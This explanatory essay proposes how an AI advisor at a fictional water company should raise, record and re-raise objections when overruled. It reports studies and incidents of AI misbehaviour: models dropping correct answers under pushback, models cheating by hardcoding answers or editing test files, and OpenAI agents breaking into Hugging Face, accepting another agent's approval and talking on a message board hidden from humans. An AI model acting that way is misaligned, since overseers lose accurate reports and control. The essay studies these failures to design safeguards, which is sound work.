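Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, put mathematical and medical questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then disputed the answers. In 43.5 per cent of cases the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in 14.7 per cent a right answer to a wrong one. Because the second figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model was wrong at first, the models gave up more than 14.7 per cent of their correct answers. Rebuttals with a citation were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Models that gave in kept to the user's view through later rebuttals 78.5 per cent of the time.

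In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi found that models accepted a user's counter-argument more often when it came as a reply in a conversation than when they judged the two answers side by side. Detailed reasoning swayed the models even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal criticism did.

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that a model that could see its own first answer was less likely to change it, yet gave too much weight to advice that contradicted that answer. An advisor may therefore ignore a manager who quietly supplies useful evidence but give in to one who disagrees without offering any.

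These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and current ones may resist pressure better. But models also gave in to pressure in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to approve the action.

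### Recording a withdrawal

An advisor that gives in too easily can keep an override out of the record. If the manager writes that the pump will be fine and the model replies that the manager is right, there is no objection to override. The escalation rule then does not apply, nobody calls the duty engineer, and after the accident the manager can truthfully testify that the advisor agreed.

The software should save the objection before the manager can reply. If the manager then proceeds, the decision should count as an override unless the model withdrew its warning because of a specific new fact. The record should include that fact and the estimated probability before and after it.

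A second copy of the model could check each withdrawn objection. Following Kim and Khashabi's result, it would receive the warning and the manager's reply side by side as two unsigned statements, without the rest of the conversation. If it still rated the danger above the threshold, the objection would stand. The second copy would have the same gaps in its knowledge as the first, so this check would catch withdrawals made under pressure but few other mistakes.

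The quarterly reviewers should also examine withdrawn warnings. If five of 50 withdrawn warnings were about pumps that later failed, the model withdraws warnings too easily, because a 10 per cent failure rate is five times the company's threshold.

### Persuasive warnings that are wrong

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for changing others' minds. Both tried to steer quiz-takers towards particular answers, and the model was better at it whether those answers were correct or wrong.

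A manager therefore can't judge an objection by how convincing it sounds. If a language model wrote a convincing case for each of the pump software's 190 false warnings a year, the company might shut down many more healthy pumps than it did when the warnings were short and clumsy.

The company can limit the model to one objection in a fixed form that gives the risk, its estimated probability, the grounds and the fact that would most change the estimate. The model may answer questions about the evidence but should not reopen the argument unprompted. The supplier should train the model on whether its stated probabilities match what happens. It should avoid training the model on how often managers heed its warnings, since that would reward persuasive wording whether or not the warnings were true.

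### Gomez's test of a reporting tool

In the experiments on pushback, somebody had already asked the model for its view. An advisor that does its own work also has to raise problems it finds without being asked. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested whether a reporting tool makes models more likely to do this.

She gave eight models from five companies nine programming problems whose automatic tests were defective. Most of the tests rejected some valid answers, and some contained wrong data. A model could write an honest solution and risk failing, or cheat by building the expected answers into its program or editing the test files. Each model tried each problem five times under each set of instructions, which made 360 runs per set.

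Models received a tool for reporting a problem to human reviewers, a written policy that defined and prohibited cheating, both, or neither. The last column of the table leaves out runs in which the model edited a test file but submitted a solution that passed Gomez's separate checks. She counts these runs as cheating because the model tampered with the test, but a reader who cares only about wrong answers might not.

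| What the model received | Runs with cheating, out of 360 | Share | Share without edits alongside a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Reporting tool | 54 | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Written policy | 35 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Both | 19 | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The tool and the policy together reduced cheating the most under either count, but the policy did more than the tool. Under the narrower count, adding the tool to the policy prevented only four more cases of cheating in 360 runs. A short instruction not to cheat, with no tool or policy document, reduced the cheating rate to 16.9 per cent under the broader count.

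Six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely when they had both the reporting tool and the policy. The other two were Google's. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's cheating rate fell from 55.6 to 24.4 per cent, still the highest of any model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 24.4 to 17.8 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more often with the tool alone or the policy alone than with neither, though with 45 runs per condition this could be chance. When it had both, it never used the reporting tool, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used it in more than half of its runs.

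The models filed 154 reports, of which 153 correctly identified the defect, according to another AI model that compared them with a list of known faults. The main results count all 43 of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's reports as accurate, which is hard to reconcile with an appendix stating that some of them concerned problems with no listed defect. Only two reports came from runs in which the model also cheated. The reporting tool did not lead models to give up on the problems, since they solved 50.6 per cent of them with neither addition and 52.5 per cent with both.

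The models often noticed a defect without reporting it. Claude Fable 5 correctly described the fault in its reasoning or code comments in 176 of 225 runs, but mentioned it in its submitted answer in only 23. Even with the reporting tool available, it filed just 13 accurate reports in 90 runs. A company that reads only an advisor's final answers could therefore miss dangers the advisor has identified. When the tool was available, reading the reasoning alone revealed the defect in 38.2 per cent of runs, and reading the reports as well raised this to 48.3 per cent.

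The study's main weakness is its small set of problems. All nine came from one source of programming contests, and the cheating rate without the tool or policy ranged from 2.5 per cent on one problem to 77.5 per cent on another. Gomez also screened 14 models and left out the six that cheated least, so 23.6 per cent overstates how often models in general would cheat on such problems.

The instructions also told models with the tool that reporting was always preferable to cheating, and told those with both additions that they must report a conflict rather than proceed. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having a reporting tool from the effect of being told to use it.

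The experiment tests whether a model reports a defect, not how it behaves after a person overrules it. No person answered the reports. Instead, the tool returned a fixed receipt stating that the report was queued for human review, and the model could then finish the task. In an earlier study (2025), Gomez found that a reporting channel also made models much less likely to take harmful action in a simulated blackmail scenario.

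### Tasks without a safe exit

OpenAI's agents faced a similar problem on a much larger scale in July 2026, while taking a security test with 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the agents' behaviour. Agents with solvable tasks may have finished sooner and had less reason to look for help, but that also fits OpenAI's explanation.

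Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, though they had obtained it by cheating. They believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had found it, so they continued the attack to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this. A person who read a plain report of what the agents were trying to do could have corrected the mistake and stopped them.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It found three to six such agents, or at most one in 200 transcripts, and none of them told a human. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. One agent called for urgent containment, but it did so on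 the message board, where only other agents would see it.

The count is approximate because METR used an AI model to search the transcripts. The model initially returned ten cases, some of them false, and may have missed others. METR also found its AI assistants generally unreliable. Even if the true number were ten times higher, very few agents would have considered telling anyone.

One agent asked the board whether it should e-mail the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning deceiving or manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped it. The agents could evidently raise objections with one another and respect them, but nobody had given them a human to raise objections with.

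How an organisation scores the work affects whether a model stops. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a test and nothing for either failing or reporting that the task is broken. Cheating is then worth trying whenever it has any chance of success. Suppose instead that the model earns 0.5 points for correctly reporting a broken task and loses 1 point if it is caught cheating. If q is the chance that cheating succeeds unnoticed, cheating earns q − (1 − q) points on average, which exceeds 0.5 only when q is above 75 per cent. OpenAI is similarly expanding its use of graders, programs that score a model during training, to reward models that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

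A manager at the water company could ask its advisor for an impossible schedule without noticing. For example, there may be no weekend schedule that keeps the reservoir above 20 per cent without pump 3 or the standby pump. An advisor that must always produce a schedule might do so by assuming that people will use less water than usual. The company should let it answer that no schedule meets the conditions, and say which condition the manager would have to relax.

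### The developers' rules on disagreement

Anthropic and OpenAI have written down how their models should disagree with the person they are working for. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to point out when a course of action seems mistaken, while respecting that person's final decision. Claude may raise concerns in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It must not resist by deceiving anyone or sabotaging the work.

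Doing a task badly on purpose counts as deception. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic asking Claude to either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not helping. Claude does not have to give its reasons, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* reports that Claude may refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic.

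The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec asks a model to point out briefly and respectfully when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the business using the model, and that business's instructions above the user's. A model should decline an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one.

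The two sets of rules would lead to the same behaviour in most disagreements about a pump. They differ more when a request is lawful and breaks no rule but still seems wrong. Anthropic leaves Claude more room to decline on ethical grounds, while an OpenAI model would more often state its concern and comply. The rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the experiments on pushback show that a model may not behave that way.

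Neither approach guarantees that anyone else hears about the disagreement. An objection in a conversation stays there unless the business using the model saves it. Anthropic states in its constitution that some Claude models working inside the company can escalate concerns directly. It gives no figures for how many concerns the models have raised or what happened to them, so outsiders can't tell how well the channel works. OpenAI promises to reward models in training for flagging broken tasks, but does not describe a channel for sending those flags to a particular person.

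### One objection and one override

Here is how the exchange could work at the water company. The details are again fictional.

On Monday 3 August, the shift manager asks the advisor to change the maintenance schedule so that mechanics replace pump 5's leaking seal on the 19th instead of that Wednesday. The advisor objects before it changes anything: "The leak has grown from 2 to 5 litres an hour in ten days. Waiting until the 19th carries an 8 per cent chance of flooding the motor. Replacing the seal this Wednesday would avoid that." It attaches the leak readings.

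The manager overrides the objection and types, "New seal arrives on the 17th. We'll check the leak every morning." The reply answers the objection, because the advisor did not know the company had no seal. But the delivery date does not make the motor safer, so the advisor has no reason to withdraw the warning.

The advisor replies, "Objection 143 and your reason are on record. The new schedule is ready, with a leak check at 07:00 every day." It does not repeat the warning or add a disapproving remark. The schedule should be as good as if the advisor had agreed with the manager.

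The objection number has to come from the record store, because a language model can easily write that it has saved something when it hasn't. The software should let the model confirm that the objection is saved only after the store has returned a receipt. If the store is unavailable, the advisor should tell the manager that nothing is on file yet, and the software should keep trying to save the objection.

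An hour later the manager asks the advisor to log that a mechanic inspected the seal that morning. The advisor declines openly rather than writing a vague entry and hoping the manager won't notice. It says, "I can't enter an inspection that the maintenance system doesn't show. If a mechanic did one, they can add it. The schedule is unchanged."

Postponing the repair means weighing one risk against another, which is the manager's job. But a false inspection entry would deceive the next shift, whatever the manager's reasons. The company should list in advance the few tasks the advisor must decline, such as falsifying records or switching off an alarm that protects people. If the advisor refused every task after losing an argument, it would in effect block every decision it disliked.

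The record should label the second case as a refusal and include the request and the reason for declining it. Anthropic lets Claude decline a request without giving its reasons, which may be sensible in a conversation with a stranger, but an investigator needs to know why the company's advisor declined a task. If the manager then types the false entry, the log will show who made it.

### When to object again

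After the override, the advisor should object again only if the manager would be deciding on something materially different. For pump 5, the company could accept any of these as grounds for a new objection:

- New evidence at least doubles the estimated probability, here from 8 to 16 per cent.
- Somebody misses one of the promised leak checks.
- The manager extends the decision, for example by putting off the repair until September.
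- A different danger appears, such as a crack in the pump's housing.

On Friday the leak reaches 9 litres an hour, and the advisor's estimate rises to 20 per cent. The new objection should start with the change: "The leak has nearly doubled since you postponed the repair." If the estimate had risen only to 10 per cent, the advisor would have logged it without interrupting anyone.

Better wording or a longer chain of reasoning about the same readings is not new evidence. If the model could object again whenever it generated another argument, it could keep objecting until it wore the manager down. A manager coming on shift should see the existing objection and the reason for the override, but the advisor should not reopen the argument.

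Evidence that the advisor overlooked is harder to classify. Suppose that after being overruled, it finds a report from March describing the same leak on another pump. The report is old, but the manager decided without it, so it should count as new if it changes the estimate enough. The advisor should admit that it missed the report earlier. Reviewers can then see whether the advisor often finds its best evidence only after an override, which may mean that it searches too little before objecting.

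### Whether objections reveal a model's preferences

Some people would also keep records of a model's objections because they might show what the model itself prefers. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously and has a team that studies whether advanced AI systems could be conscious. Fortune (2026) reports that this sets it apart from rivals such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company does not claim to know the answer.

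If there is some chance that a model has interests, recording what it consistently objects to or declines takes little effort and is a way to start learning what those interests are. Its developer may not already know them. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that training may lead Claude to prefer a pronoun other than "it", even if nobody intends that.

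Anthropic has already acted on evidence of this kind. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4, the model consistently avoided harmful tasks and tended to end abusive conversations when it could. In August 2025 the company let it end such conversations with real users. That November, Anthropic promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had become attached to a model.

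The argument against is that developers train models to talk about disagreement in a particular way, so a record of their objections may mostly reflect that training. Small changes in instructions also have large effects. In Gomez's experiment, models filed reports in 16.4 per cent of runs when they had only the tool and in 26.4 per cent when they also had the policy and its stronger instructions. It would be odd to conclude that the policy made the models want to report defects more. And if a model drops an objection as soon as the user shows displeasure, it is hard to tell whether the objection or its withdrawal expressed a preference.

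The fact that a model was trained does not settle whether it has preferences, because people also get many of their preferences from their upbringing. People's preferences usually stay fairly stable when someone rephrases a question, and people will often give something up to satisfy them. A researcher could look for the same signs in a model by offering it the same choice in many wordings, or by letting it avoid a task if it gives up something else it tends to choose. A stable pattern would be evidence that the model has a preference, in the sense of a consistent tendency to choose, but would not show that the model felt anything.

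Treating the model as a kind of person has its own risks. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticise Anthropic for writing about Claude's "consciousness" and "wellbeing", and examine the harm that humanising an AI system can do. They want the company to base its ethical terms on human rights law instead. At the water company, a manager who believed that overriding the advisor would upset it might run fewer pumps to spare its feelings, leaving the town short of water.

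Most override records are poor evidence of the advisor's preferences. A warning that a seal may fail is a prediction about a pump, and it would be just as useful if the advisor had no preferences. Refusals are somewhat better evidence because they concern what the model itself will do, but this company had told the advisor which tasks to decline, so its refusals would mostly reflect that list.

A developer that wants to study its models' preferences should therefore run separate tests. The water company doesn't need to add a field for the advisor's feelings. If it already stores the model version, the instructions and the exact text, researchers can use these records later, as long as the company first removes the details about its staff.
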